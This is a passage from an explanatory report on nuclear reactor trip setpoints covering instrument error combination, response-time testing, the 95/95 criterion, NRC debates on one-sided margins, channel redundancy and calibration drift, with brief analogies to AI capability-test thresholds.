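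Another trip in the U.S. EPR detects speed without calculating a rate at all. Its setpoint follows the steam pressure from 102 psi below, but the setpoint can fall by no more than 29 psi per minute. In a slow, controlled cooldown, the setpoint keeps its distance and the trip never acts. If a steam pipe breaks and the pressure falls faster than that, the pressure catches up with the setpoint:

time to trip signal = 102 / (*r* − 29) minutes, with *r* in psi per minute

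At 131 psi per minute this takes one minute, and at about 1,050 psi per minute it takes six seconds, not counting the channel's own delay. A brief fluctuation of a few psi cannot cause a trip, because the pressure has to close the whole gap. The drawback is that the plant must lose at least 102 psi before it trips.

### Lead-lag compensation

The Westinghouse overtemperature ΔT trip has a different problem. Its temperature sensors are slow, and by the time they show a dangerous value the core may be well past it. The trip therefore uses lead-lag compensation, which adds an amount proportional to the signal's rate of change and then smooths the result. If *x* is the measured signal and *y* the compensated one,

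τ₂ × d*y*/d*t* + *y* = *x* + τ₁ × d*x*/d*t*

where the lead time constant τ₁ is longer than the lag time constant τ₂. On a steady ramp, the compensated signal ends up ahead of the measured one by *r* × (τ₁ − τ₂).

Suppose ΔT rises by 1 °F per second and the sensors have a time constant of 5 seconds, so the measured ΔT settles 5 °F below the true value. With τ₁ = 8 seconds and τ₂ = 3 seconds, the compensator adds 1 × (8 − 3) = 5 °F, which cancels the error. The trip also compensates the average coolant temperature it uses to calculate its moving setpoint. When the coolant is heating quickly, the setpoint drops early and the rising ΔT reaches it sooner. Westinghouse's *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* gives the basis for this trip and its overpower counterpart, and the NRC accepted it for use in licensing.

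The compensator amplifies noise along with real temperature rises. It initially multiplies any sudden jump in the signal by τ₁/τ₂, here 8/3, so a flicker of 0.6 °F becomes 1.6 °F before it fades. Engineers can add another filter to smooth the signal, but each second of filtering shortens the lead by a second.

The U.S. EPR continuously calculates its margin to the boiling crisis and trips when that margin gets too small, but the calculation is too slow for the fastest events. For those, the plant has to start with enough margin to last until another trip acts. The designers find the event that uses up the most margin in that time and include that amount in the limits on normal operation.

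### Accurate but slow

Ordinary calibration compares the channel's reading with a known, steady input, so a slow sensor can pass. Many pressure transmitters have an adjustable damping control, which a technician may set wrongly during calibration. Suppose such an error raises the time constant in the earlier example from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The reading is still exact at steady pressure, but on a ramp of 20 psi per second it is 50 psi low instead of 10. The total delay grows from 2 seconds to 4, and the overshoot from 40 psi to 80.

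Lowering the setpoint by 40 psi would compensate for the delay at that rate, but if pressure rose at 40 psi per second, the overshoot would still be 40 psi more than the change allows for. It would be better to restore the channel's speed. If a channel fails the response time requirement in its technical specifications, the licensee has to treat it as faulty, even if its readings are accurate. The other channels can still trip the reactor, unless the same technician made the same mistake on all of them.

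Technicians can find the fault only by changing the input during a test. In a ramp test, they steadily raise the pressure on the transmitter and a fast reference sensor, and measure how much later the transmitter reaches the setpoint. In a step test, they change the pressure suddenly. AMS, which sells response time testing, explains in *Noise Analysis* (2022) that ramp tests are more common because most accident analyses assume ramp-like pressure changes.

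Noise analysis needs no artificial input. Turbulence and other disturbances make the pressure and temperature fluctuate slightly in a running plant, and a slow sensor smooths out the quick fluctuations more than a fast one does. Engineers record the sensor's output and infer its time constant from how much of the quick fluctuation remains. Wu and colleagues used operating data in a similar way to get their figure of 8.4 seconds. According to AMS, noise, step and ramp tests normally give comparable results if the assumptions about the transmitter and the input signal hold.

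A new transmitter can pass a ramp test on the bench and still respond slowly once it is connected to a partly blocked sensing line. Some sensing lines contain snubbers, small restrictions that protect the instrument from pressure pulses. The NRC (1992) warned that a test made directly at the instrument will not detect the delay from a snubber, and that foreign material collecting in one can slow the response further. Noise analysis includes the sensing line, but it can only be done while the plant is running (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019).

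Plant owners have long wanted to do fewer response time tests. *Meeting with the Boiling Water Reactor Owners Group Response Time Testing Committee* (Wermiel, 1993) describes talks about a proposal to eliminate selected tests. In 2000, NRC staff questioned the owner of Millstone 3, a Connecticut plant, about a request to stop measuring the response times of its pressure sensors. The owner wanted to rely on a generic Westinghouse analysis that gives some sensor models a fixed "allocated" response time to use instead of a measured one. The analysis covered Millstone's pressure transmitters but listed no allocated time for them.

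Less testing would reduce workers' radiation exposure and human errors, which is partly why *Investigation of Response Time Testing Requirements* recommended changes to the test programme. But the same study found that monitoring a sensor's drift cannot reveal a misadjusted damping control, while ramp, step and noise tests can. An allocated response time is therefore a reasonable substitute for a measured one only where any fault that slows the sensor would also show up in its calibration. Technicians who adjust a sensor's damping should then retest its response time.

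## Combining instrument errors by the square root of the sum of squares

Once the analytical limit includes the response time, the remaining allowance is for instrument error. Engineers can estimate how large each source's error might be, but they need a single number, the channel uncertainty, to subtract from the analytical limit.

The standard method for combining unrelated instrument errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. Errors of 3 and 4 psi then combine to √(9 + 16) = 5 psi. Adding the errors directly would give 7 psi, which is large enough even if both reach their limits in the same direction at once. But when errors are unrelated, some usually push the reading up while others push it down, so the real total is nearly always smaller than the direct sum.

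US rules do not prescribe this formula. According to NRC guidance, IEEE 603-1991, an engineering standard that applies to some plants, only requires a documented method for determining the allowance. In March 1977 the NRC asked several owners of Westinghouse plants how they determined their setpoints, and Westinghouse responded by developing a statistical method. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Tuley and Miller, 1984) describes this method and names increased margin as a direct benefit. The IEC's international standard *Nuclear power plants* (2002) covers both the square-root method and plain addition.

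### Random, dependent and biased errors

A random error is as likely to push the reading up as down. Engineers can't predict its value on a given day, but they can estimate its usual size. Two random errors are independent if knowing the size and direction of one doesn't help predict the other. For example, a change in the sensor's supply voltage has no obvious connection to rounding in the digital electronics.

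Errors are dependent when they are related, usually because they share a cause. To calibrate a pressure transmitter, a technician applies a pressure, measures it with an accurate gauge and reads the transmitter's output on a voltmeter. The technician can't measure the transmitter's response more accurately than the gauge and voltmeter allow, and the same is true when measuring its drift later. In *Westinghouse Generic Setpoint Methodology*, Tuley (2012) therefore adds the test equipment's error to both the calibration error and the drift before squaring each sum.

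A bias is an error that keeps the same sign. Some water-level sensors, for instance, compare the pressure at the bottom of a vessel with the pressure under a reference column of water. If the column heats up, its water becomes less dense and the level reads too high every time. When engineers know the size and direction of a bias, they can correct for it during calibration and leave it out of the sum. Otherwise they add it in full, and if they don't know its direction, they assume the worse one.

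The formula for the channel uncertainty *U* is then

*U* = √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + …) + *B*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the allowances for independent random errors and *B* is the total bias in the dangerous direction. If *a* and *b* depend on each other, (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*².

NuScale (2018) gives an example with eight errors, measured in percent of the instrument's span (the range over which technicians calibrate it):

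- Three independent random errors of 1.0 each
- Two dependent random errors of 1.5 and 2.0
- One random error of 2.5 with a very irregular distribution, which NuScale treats as a bias in both directions
- One bias of +3.0 and one of −4.0

The random part is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 3.5²) = 3.9 percent. In the positive direction, the biases add 2.5 + 3.0, bringing the total to +9.4 percent. In the negative direction, they add 2.5 + 4.0, bringing it to −10.4 percent. A high-pressure trip would need the negative figure, because a channel that reads low trips late. Putting all eight errors under the square root, as though they were random and independent, would have given only 6.4 percent.

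NuScale does not let the +3.0 and −4.0 biases cancel. The 2011 version of Arnholt's mPower report allowed opposing biases of known size to offset each other, but the May 2012 revision omits that provision. Omitting it is safer because two biases can cancel only if both are present at the same time.

### Why the squares add

Let *X* and *Y* be two errors that each average zero over many measurements. The total error is *X* + *Y*, and the average of its square is

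average of (*X* + *Y*)² = average of *X*² + average of *Y*² + 2 × average of *XY*

If the errors are independent, the positive and negative values of *XY* cancel out on average and the last term disappears. For an error that averages zero, the average square is the variance, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation σ. So the variances add:

σ² of the total = σ² of *X* + σ² of *Y*

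An allowance is usually a multiple of the error's standard deviation. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95 percent of errors fall within two standard deviations of the mean. If every allowance is the same multiple *k* of its error's standard deviation, multiplying the equation by *k*² turns the variances into squared allowances, which gives the formula. The same steps work for any number of errors.

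The derivation requires the errors to be independent and centred on zero. If they aren't independent, the *XY* term stays. The slow digital transmitter in the earlier response-time example breaks the second condition, because it made every trip 4 psi late. If the random errors in that channel came to 30 psi, adding the 4 psi in full would give 34 psi. Squaring it along with the rest would give 30.3 psi, which raises the total by only 0.3 psi.

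Finally, each allowance has to cover the same share of its errors. In NuScale's example, a manufacturer states an accuracy of ±6 psig at three standard deviations. To combine this with allowances at two standard deviations, engineers first multiply it by 2/3, which gives ±4 psig. Leaving it at ±6 psig would be safe but would make the total larger than necessary. Treating a one-standard-deviation figure as a two-standard-deviation figure would make the total too small.

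### The mPower pressure channel

Arnholt works through the method for a channel that trips when pressure gets too high, using typical values rather than those of a particular plant. The analytical limit is 1047.0 psig. The channel consists of a pressure transmitter and a digital protection system. Its span runs from 100 to 1200 psig, so 1 percent of span is 11 psi.

| Source of error | Where the figure comes from | Allowance (psi) | Square | Share of total |
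|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment of the sensor | Set at 2.5% of span | 27.50 | 756.25 | 76.8% |
| Sensor drift | Manufacturer | 13.75 | 189.06 | 19.2% |
| Calibration setting | Limit in plant procedures | 5.50 | 30.25 | 3.1% |
| Sensor accuracy | Manufacturer | 2.75 | 7.56 | 0.8% |
| Digital system accuracy | Manufacturer | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.1% |
| Test equipment | One quarter of sensor accuracy | 0.69 | 0.48 | under 0.1% |
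| Power supply | Manufacturer | 0.55 | 0.30 | under 0.1% |

The calibration setting needs its own allowance because technicians may leave the instrument up to 0.5 percent of span away from the intended value. This tolerance is twice the sensor's stated accuracy, and Arnholt accepts it in order to reduce maintenance time. The digital system contributes little error. According to an unissued draft that the NRC later released, the trip logic in such a system typically adds none, although converting the sensor's signal to digital form can add some.

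Arnholt assumes that the channel has no known biases and that none of the errors depend on each other. The squares add up to 985.1, so

channel uncertainty = √985.1 = 31.4 psi

limiting trip setpoint = 1047.0 − 31.4 = 1015.6 psig

Arnholt then subtracts a further margin of 55 psi, or 5 percent of span, based on engineering judgement:

nominal trip setpoint = 1015.6 − 55.0 = 960.6 psig

Pressure in normal operation goes no higher than 892.0 psig, so there are 68.6 psi between normal operation and a trip.

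The 2011 and 2012 versions of the report give the same analytical limit, seven errors and two setpoints, but a figure in the 2011 version prints the margin as 5.5 psig. This must be a misprint, because the text beside it gives 55 and the two setpoints are 55.0 psi apart. The 2012 figure has the correct number. The 2011 text gives two reasons for the margin, covering rounding errors and helping to avoid needless trips, but lowering a high-pressure setpoint makes needless trips more likely. The 2012 text replaces that reason with the need to leave room for the initial assumptions in the calculation.

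In a draft evaluation in August 2012, NRC staff accepted Arnholt's rules for random, dependent and biased errors. The approval covered the method but not the numbers in the example. The setpoint analysis for an mPower reactor would have to match the plant's final design before anyone loaded fuel.

### What happens if the errors are related

The result depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. This is what happens to the same seven numbers under other assumptions:

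| Treatment | Channel uncertainty (psi) | Limiting trip setpoint (psig) |
|---|---|---|
| All seven errors independent | 31.4 | 1015.6 |
| Test equipment error added to drift and to calibration setting before squaring | 31.8 | 1015.2 |
| Drift and environment always move together | 41.7 | 1005.3 |
| Environment added in full, outside the square root | 42.6 | 1004.4 |
| All seven added directly | 51.8 | 995.2 |

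The second row follows Tuley's treatment of test equipment. It makes almost no difference here because the test equipment is so accurate, but grouping related errors can matter more in other cases. For the sensor errors in one water-level channel, Tuley and Miller got 1.66 percent of span when they added the related errors first and 1.32 percent when they treated all the errors as independent.

A link between drift and environment would be much more serious, because these are the two largest errors. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The *XY* term then comes back:

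*U* = √(985.1 + 2ρ × 13.75 × 27.50) = √(985.1 + 756.3ρ)

At ρ = 0.5 the channel uncertainty is 36.9 psi, and at ρ = 1 it is 41.7 psi. A negative correlation would make it smaller than the 31.4 psi at ρ = 0.

Tuley argues that drift and temperature effects are unrelated in practice because of how technicians measure drift. They check the transmitter during a shutdown, at about the same temperature and pressure as when they calibrated it, so a temperature effect should not show up as drift. This only works if the conditions are the same. NuScale requires technicians to record the temperature at each calibration, since otherwise nobody could tell drift from the effect of a warmer room.

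Even with perfect records, Tuley's argument shows only that the drift figure does not contain a temperature effect. A transmitter in a hot room might still drift further, and in the same direction as the heat pushes its reading. Arnholt says only that there are "no known interdependencies". That is a reasonable starting point for an example, but a real plant could check it by comparing drift in hot and cool locations.

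Adding all seven errors directly avoids the question, but it adds another 20 psi to the allowance. It also gives some extra protection. If the errors are independent and their total follows a bell curve, the total would exceed 31.4 psi in either direction about one time in 20, but would exceed 51.8 psi only about one time in 1,000. The square-root method is still better for independent errors, because engineers can decide how much protection they want and calculate the allowance for it. With direct addition, the protection depends on how many errors are on the list.

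### The largest error decides the result

The environmental error accounts for about 77 percent of the variance. A perfectly accurate sensor would eliminate the 2.75 psi term but reduce the channel uncertainty by only 0.1 psi. Halving the environmental allowance would reduce it from 31.4 to 20.4 psi.

Arnholt lets engineers ignore an independent random error that is less than a tenth of another one in the same device, because its square is less than a hundredth as large and it raises the total by at most about half a percent. Dropping the power supply, test equipment and digital system errors from the mPower channel changes the result by 0.03 psi. The shortcut would be unsafe for biases, which are added in full however small they are.

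Arnholt combines the effects of temperature, humidity, radiation and earthquakes into a single allowance of 2.5 percent of span, after confirming that this is conservative compared with the manufacturer's data. The final 31.4 psi depends mostly on this round number, which is one of the roughest in the calculation, so the result is less precise than a figure given to a tenth of a psi would normally be. An AI pause trigger would have the same problem if the largest error in a capability test were poorly estimated, and measuring the smaller errors more precisely would hardly help.

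A dominant error also weakens the argument that the total error follows a bell curve. NuScale relies partly on the central limit theorem, which holds that the sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve even if the individual errors don't follow one. The approximation is best when no single error dominates, but in the mPower channel the shape of the total depends heavily on the shape of the environmental error.

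If the environmental error were equally likely to fall anywhere between −27.5 and +27.5 psi, an allowance of 31.4 psi would still cover about 95 percent of cases. But if the room were always either very hot or very cold, so that the error was always −27.5 or +27.5 psi, the total error would exceed 31.4 psi about 30 percent of the time. Adding the 27.5 psi in full to the 15.1 psi from the other six errors gives an allowance of 42.6 psi, which the total would exceed only about 2 percent of the time. Both Arnholt and NuScale require errors with very irregular distributions to be added in full this way.

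Tuley goes further for sensors that must work during an accident. Manufacturers often give the effect of extreme heat, radiation or an earthquake as a plus-or-minus figure, which many engineers read as a random error. Tuley prefers to treat these effects as biases and adds them outside the square root. The two readings can differ because a plus-or-minus figure may describe how a group of tested transmitters varied, while the one installed in the plant might shift the same way every time it gets hot. The mPower sensor is in a mild environment, so most of its 27.5 psi does not fall under Tuley's rule. The part for earthquakes would, but Arnholt puts it under the square root with the rest.

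### How much the margin covers

Westinghouse uses the same arithmetic in reverse. Its engineers start with a nominal setpoint, chosen by judgement or because it has worked well in the past, and check that the distance to the analytical limit is at least as large as the channel uncertainty. In Tuley's example, low coolant pressure triggers the injection of emergency cooling water. The analytical limit is 1,740 psig and the setpoint is 1,850 psig, so the channel uncertainty can be at most 110 psi, or 13.8 percent of the channel's 800 psi span.

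By the same check, the mPower channel needs 31.4 psi and has 86.4 psi available. Even direct addition would require 51.8 psi, so the nominal setpoint of 960.6 psig is low enough under every treatment in the table. The 55 psi margin chosen by judgement protects this channel more than the choice of formula does.

A plant that needed more room above normal operation might not keep all of that margin. The May 2012 revision of the mPower report, prepared by Iftikhar Rana, requires the margin to be at least as large as the tolerance used in periodic tests, which is 15.1 psi for this channel. With the smallest permitted margin, the nominal setpoint would be 1000.5 psig. That would still be low enough, with about 5 psi to spare, if drift and environmental errors always moved together, but too high if all seven errors reached their limits in the same direction.

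## The 95/95 criterion

The square-root formula requires a reliable allowance for each error, which engineers usually have to estimate from a limited number of measurements. Ten transmitters on a test bench may happen to be more accurate than the thousands that customers will later install. The 95/95 criterion guards against this by requiring an allowance wide enough to give 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the errors in question fall within it.

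### Tolerance intervals

Suppose a manufacturer measures the errors of ten transmitters at the same pressure, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2 psi. Engineers could calculate two very different intervals from them.

A confidence interval for the mean gives a range for the average error of all transmitters of this type, here ±1.4 psi at 95 percent confidence. A tolerance interval is a range that contains a stated share of the individual errors. To contain 95 percent of them at 95 percent confidence, it has to be ±6.8 psi. A setpoint calculation needs the tolerance interval because the trip depends on the particular transmitter in the plant, whose error may be far from average. Using the interval for the mean would make the allowance nearly five times too small.

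The half-widths below are multiples of the sample's standard deviation and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution:

| Number of measurements | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95/95 tolerance interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±8.98 | ±37.67 |
| 3 | ±2.48 | ±9.92 |
| 10 | ±0.72 | ±3.38 |
| 30 | ±0.37 | ±2.55 |
| Very many | close to 0 | ±1.96 |

As the amount of data grows, the width of the confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero, but the tolerance interval narrows only to about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, because individual transmitters still differ however well engineers know the average.

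The tolerance multipliers for two and three measurements come from a table in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*. For larger samples, a standard approximation is

*k* ≈ 1.96 × √[(*n* − 1)(1 + 1/*n*) / χ²]

where *n* is the number of measurements and χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 95 percent of the time. For ten measurements χ² is 3.33, so *k* ≈ 1.96 × √(9 × 1.1 / 3.33) = 3.38. The 1/*n* allows for error in the sample's mean. The rest of the correction allows for a sample that varies too little by chance. About one sample of ten in every 20 has a standard deviation less than 61 percent of the true one.

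The 95 percent confidence describes how often the method works. If many laboratories each tested ten transmitters and used the multiplier 3.38, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain at least 95 percent of all the errors. If they used 1.96 instead, little more than a third would.

### When the data are too few

Engineers can collect plenty of data on some errors, such as a transmitter's inaccuracy under normal room conditions. They have far less data on how it behaves in an earthquake or after an accident, because the tests are expensive and laboratories usually run them on only a few units. In 2014, several industry commenters told the NRC that the multipliers for small samples could use up the entire margin between the analytical limit and normal operation. The plant would then trip needlessly, or might not be able to run at all.

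The mPower pressure channel can show how this might happen. Suppose engineers had based its environmental allowance of 27.5 psi on tests of some transmitters, and had found a standard deviation of 14.0 psi. With very many transmitters the allowance would still be 27.5 psi, but with fewer it would grow:

| Transmitters tested | Allowance for environment (psi) | Limiting trip setpoint (psig) |
|---|---|---|
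| Very many | 27.5 | 1015.6 |
| 30 | 35.8 | 1008.2 |
| 10 | 47.4 | 997.2 |
| 3 | 139.1 | 907.1 |
| 2 | 528.6 | 518.2 |

Pressure reaches 892 psig in normal operation. With three transmitters, the limiting setpoint would be only 15 psi above that. With two, the setpoint would be so low that the reactor would trip long before it reached normal pressure.

Commenters also said it was hard to get data that demonstrably met the criterion. Manufacturers often publish an accuracy figure without saying how many units they tested or what share of errors the figure covers. Four of the seven allowances in the mPower channel come directly from a manufacturer.

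In the draft replies, the NRC staff author accepted most of this, calling 95/95 "a desirable goal rather than a necessary condition". Licensees should use the best data available, and if the data fell short, they could explain in writing why they had used them, without a formal analysis. NuScale had objected that applying 95/95 to the action points in emergency procedures could make operators act too early. The author agreed that some of these points may call for a best estimate instead.

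But the author would keep the goal. If strict 95/95 puts a setpoint inside the range of normal operation, moving it out makes it less conservative. The interval is wide because engineers know too little about the transmitters, and a smaller multiplier does not add to what they know. An unissued NRC draft from 2015 suggests other remedies for a plant without enough room, including different instruments, more accurate test equipment and shorter intervals between calibrations. If engineers have measured an error only twice, the obvious remedy is to test more units, but that may be too expensive.

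### Bounding estimates in the 2018 standard

Earlier editions of the industry's own standard explained how to combine errors but did not specify how conservative each allowance had to be. The current edition, the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), adopts a compromise by requiring the allowance for each independent random error to meet 95/95. The NRC's 2021 guide, which endorses the standard without exceptions, explains that engineers then combine the allowances at the same number of standard deviations, and the result represents the random error of the whole channel at 95/95. The society reaffirmed the standard in 2025.

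If there are too few data to justify a statistical estimate, engineers must choose a bounding estimate, a value they judge the error will not exceed, and document their reasons. Under the standard, they then treat this value "as a 95/95 term in the uncertainty analysis".

The exception does not cover every error. A commenter quoted in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) points out that, under the standard, drift and the instrument's basic accuracy should not be among the errors with too little data. The NRC agreed, although its guide quotes only the general clause. The exclusion makes sense because plants routinely test for these errors and can collect more data every year.

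A bounding estimate avoids the impossible setpoint, but it removes the link between the size of the allowance and the amount of evidence. An engineer who has only three measurements must use a multiplier of 9.92 with a tolerance interval, but with a bounding estimate the engineer has no formula for how much wider the allowance should be for three tests than for 300. Two careful engineers could choose different values from the same data and both call the resulting channel uncertainty 95/95.

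If the largest error seen in testing is used as a bounding estimate, it takes 59 tests, as in Wilks's method, to be 95 percent confident that it covers at least 95 percent of all errors, ignoring their sign. Three tests give 14 percent confidence and ten give 40 percent. The staff author expected a bounding value to be at least as large as the largest observed error. Someone had suggested treating that error as three standard deviations, which would reduce it by a third before it went into the formula, and the author saw no clear justification for this. With that reduction, three tests would give only about 1 percent confidence if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

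A poor judgement can also go unnoticed in the total. If a proper 95/95 value for the mPower channel's environmental allowance were 40 psi instead of 27.5, the channel uncertainty should be 42.8 psi, not 31.4. Routine calibration would not reveal the mistake, because technicians test the sensor in ordinary conditions and the allowance is partly for extreme ones.

Still, a bounding estimate can be better than a statistic. If engineers know the highest temperature the room can reach and how the sensor's materials respond to heat, they can calculate a limit that covers nearly every possible error, even with only two test results. The tolerance interval uses none of this knowledge, which is partly why it gives an absurd 529 psi for two transmitters. Because the standard requires written reasons, a reviewer can also challenge the reasoning.

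The compromise therefore seems reasonable for reactor instruments, but the 95/95 label on the total is misleading when most of the variance comes from a judgement. Engineers could avoid this by stating, next to the result, what share of the variance rests on judgement. Anyone who used bounding estimates for an AI capability test could do the same.

### One side or two

For a high-pressure trip, only errors that make the channel read low are dangerous. Many in the industry therefore think the margin should be based on those errors alone.

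If the total error follows a normal distribution, 2.5 percent of errors lie more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean and another 2.5 percent lie more than 1.96 below it. A margin of 1.96 standard deviations therefore leaves a 2.5 percent chance that the channel trips beyond the analytical limit. If engineers accept a 5 percent chance, they need only 1.645 standard deviations. For the mPower channel, the two choices work out as follows:

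| | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the standard deviation | 1.96 | 1.645 |
| Chance of tripping beyond the analytical limit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Margin (psi) | 31.4 | 26.4 |
| Limiting trip setpoint (psig) | 1015.6 | 1020.6 |

In *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, Hutchins (2014) argued for the one-sided margin on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association. Hutchins wrote that a 5 percent chance was the established basis for setpoints, and cited a General Electric method that the NRC had approved. Hutchins also objected to how the NRC's draft guide derived the 2.5 percent from the 95/95 criterion, arguing that 95/95 describes the instrument's error around the setpoint. In Hutchins's view, engineers decide separately how far to place the setpoint from the analytical limit, and could choose any number of standard deviations.

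The staff author replied that the NRC had never required either percentage. The 2.5 percent follows from the industry standard, which places the limiting setpoint below the analytical limit by at least the full channel uncertainty. If that uncertainty covers 95 percent of errors and the errors are symmetric, only half of the remaining 5 percent are in the unsafe direction. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve.

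The author also argued that engineers should use two-sided statistics because instrument errors are two-sided, with manufacturers quoting them as plus or minus a number. This is the weakest part of the reply, because errors can go both ways and still be dangerous in only one direction, and a statistician can calculate a one-sided limit from the same data. The author conceded that 1.645 standard deviations would give a 95 percent probability of tripping in time.

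Both sides accepted that 95/95 does not by itself determine the chance of a late trip. The author had a stronger case on the wording of the standard. A separate recommended-practice document allowed a smaller margin, but the NRC had never endorsed it. The industry's best evidence was that the NRC had already accepted some one-sided setpoints. The author regarded those as decisions about particular cases and did not propose to reopen them.

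In 2020, an anonymous commenter on the replacement draft raised the issue again, citing NuScale's earlier complaint that a two-sided approach in effect requires a 97.5 percent probability. The NRC replied that the standards committee had considered all the issues from 2014, and made no change. Paul Rebstock, the principal author of the 2014 draft, formally disagreed with two aspects of its replacement, but the NRC did not change the draft in response. The final guide does not specify what chance of tripping beyond the analytical limit is acceptable.

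For a single channel like mPower's, the disputed amount is 5 psi. If pressure is rising by 20 psi per second, those 5 psi delay the trip by a quarter of a second.

### Two channels out of four

Many trips, like the one in the AP1000 startup case, need signals from any two of four channels. The staff author estimated that one-sided setpoints would make such a system about 7.85 times more likely to trip beyond the analytical limit, and considered this increase too large "for casual acceptance".

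The draft replies give the factor without a derivation, but a short calculation reproduces it. Let *p* be the chance that one channel trips beyond the analytical limit. The system needs two channels, so it still acts in time if one or two are late. It acts late only if at least three are:

- There are four ways to have exactly three late channels, each with probability *p*³(1 − *p*).
- All four channels are late with probability *p*⁴.

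The chance that the system acts late is therefore

*P* = 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

With two-sided setpoints, *p* is 0.025 and *P* is 0.0000613, or about one in 16,300. With one-sided setpoints, *p* is 0.05 and *P* is 0.000481, or about one in 2,080. Doubling *p* multiplies *P* by 7.85 because three channels have to be late at once, so *P* grows roughly with the cube of *p*.

These probabilities apply only when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs this trip, so they are not the chances of an accident. They also leave out hardware failures, as the author noted.

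The calculation multiplies the channels' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent. NRC's *Issue 3*, on setpoint drift, gives good reasons to doubt that they are. The redundant instruments are identical, measure the same variable and work in the same conditions, so their drift would not be independent. If all four channels always had the same error, they would be late together. The chance of a late trip would then be *p*, and one-sided setpoints would only double it.

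Real channels are probably somewhere in between. As a rough model, suppose that all four channels share the same error 10 percent of the time and are independent the rest of the time:

| Relationship between the channels | Late trip, two-sided | Late trip, one-sided | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 0.006% | 0.048% | 7.85 times |
| Same error 10% of the time | 0.26% | 0.54% | 2.1 times |
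| Always the same error | 2.5% | 5% | 2 times |

Even this small amount of shared error reduces the factor of 7.85 to about 2. It also makes a late trip about 42 times more likely with two-sided setpoints, a much larger change than the one the author objected to. Shared errors therefore undermine the author's number, but they don't make one-sided setpoints any safer.

In its 2021 replies, the NRC also relied on redundancy, explaining that the 95/95 criterion applies to each channel separately and that the criterion and redundant channels together give reasonable assurance of protection. Extra channels add less protection the more of their error they share, so different kinds of sensors help more than identical ones. According to the NRC, several different signals can start most safety functions, and drift in one type of instrument should be independent of drift in the others.

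## Drift and the calibration record

Drift is the change in an instrument's output over time that has no other identified cause. Technicians can measure a transmitter's drift every time they calibrate it, whereas earthquake tests are rare. Drift was once among the most common instrument problems in the industry. From 1976 to 1978, drift beyond licence limits accounted for 10 percent of the event reports that US plants sent to the NRC, an average of 258 a year.

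The NRC judged the effect of drift on safety to be very small, although it did not try to quantify it. One reason was that pressure and other variables change so quickly in a serious accident that a slightly wrong setpoint hardly delays the trip. Another was that technicians find and correct drift during regular tests. This second argument gets weaker as the time between tests gets longer.

### What a calibration records

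The basic procedure for a high-pressure trip is short:

1. The technician slowly raises a known test pressure and records the value at which the channel trips. This is the as-found value.
2. The technician compares it with the intended setpoint.
3. If the difference is larger than the procedure allows, the technician adjusts the channel.
4. The technician repeats the test and records the new trip value, which is the as-left value.

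If the channel needs no adjustment, the as-found value is also the as-left value. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation Uncertainty of Wolsong Units* (Zhu, Lee and colleagues, 2000) adds that the as-found value must come from the first movement in the direction that matters. Exercising the instrument beforehand could free a sticking part and hide the fault.

Suppose technicians leave the mPower pressure channel set at 962 psig and find it at 969 psig 18 months later. The new as-found value minus the last as-left value gives one drift data point, +7 psi. Subtracting the nominal setpoint of 960.6 psig instead would give +8.4 psi, which includes the 1.4 psi offset left by the previous calibration.

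Even the 7 psi includes more than drift. The technician may have used a different gauge the second time, the room may have been warmer, and no instrument gives exactly the same reading twice. In the draft replies of about 2015, the NRC staff author therefore called the measured change "deviation" and kept "drift" for the part that nothing else explains.

Random measurement errors can substantially inflate an estimate of drift. Suppose a transmitter's drift has a standard deviation of 5 psi, and the gauge and the transmitter's repeatability each add an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 psi at both calibrations. The measured changes between calibrations will have a standard deviation of √(5² + 4 × 2²) = 6.4 psi. An engineer who treated all of that variation as drift would overestimate the standard deviation of drift by 28 percent.

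### Generic Letter 91-04

Around 1990, better fuel made it possible to run reactors for 24 months between refuellings instead of 18. This saved money, but licences required technicians to calibrate many instruments every 18 months, usually while the plant was shut down for refuelling. In April 1991 the NRC explained how licensees could apply for a longer interval in Generic Letter 91-04, the NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991). Licences also allow a test to be up to 25 percent late, so the longest possible gap rose from 22.5 months to 30. A licensee has to show that:

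1. past drift exceeded acceptable limits only on rare occasions;
2. engineers have determined the drift of each make, model and range of instrument "with a high probability and a high degree of confidence";
3. they have done the same for a gap of 30 months;
4. they have compared the projected drift with the setpoint calculation, and revised the setpoint or the safety analysis if necessary;
5. operators could still shut the plant down safely with the projected errors;
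6. the pass criteria in test procedures match the setpoint and safety analyses;
7. a programme will monitor drift after the change.

Under the letter, a licensee should not lengthen the calibration interval if past drift exceeded its limits more than rarely. The letter does not define how many occasions count as rare. Plants were still using the letter long after it was issued, and the NRC applied it to the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina after an application in 2017.

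### The Perry drift study

The Perry plant, a boiling-water reactor in Ohio, applied for 24-month calibration intervals in June 1999. NRC reviewers sent 15 questions about its drift study, and its operator, FENOC, replied in *Response to Request for Additional Information Related to a License Amendment* (2000). The study covered about 1,160 valid calibrations over eight years. Nineteen, or 1.6 percent, found a setpoint beyond its allowable value because of drift, not counting transmitters with a known oil-leak fault. FENOC considered this rare, since even a correct 95/95 allowance leaves some errors outside it.

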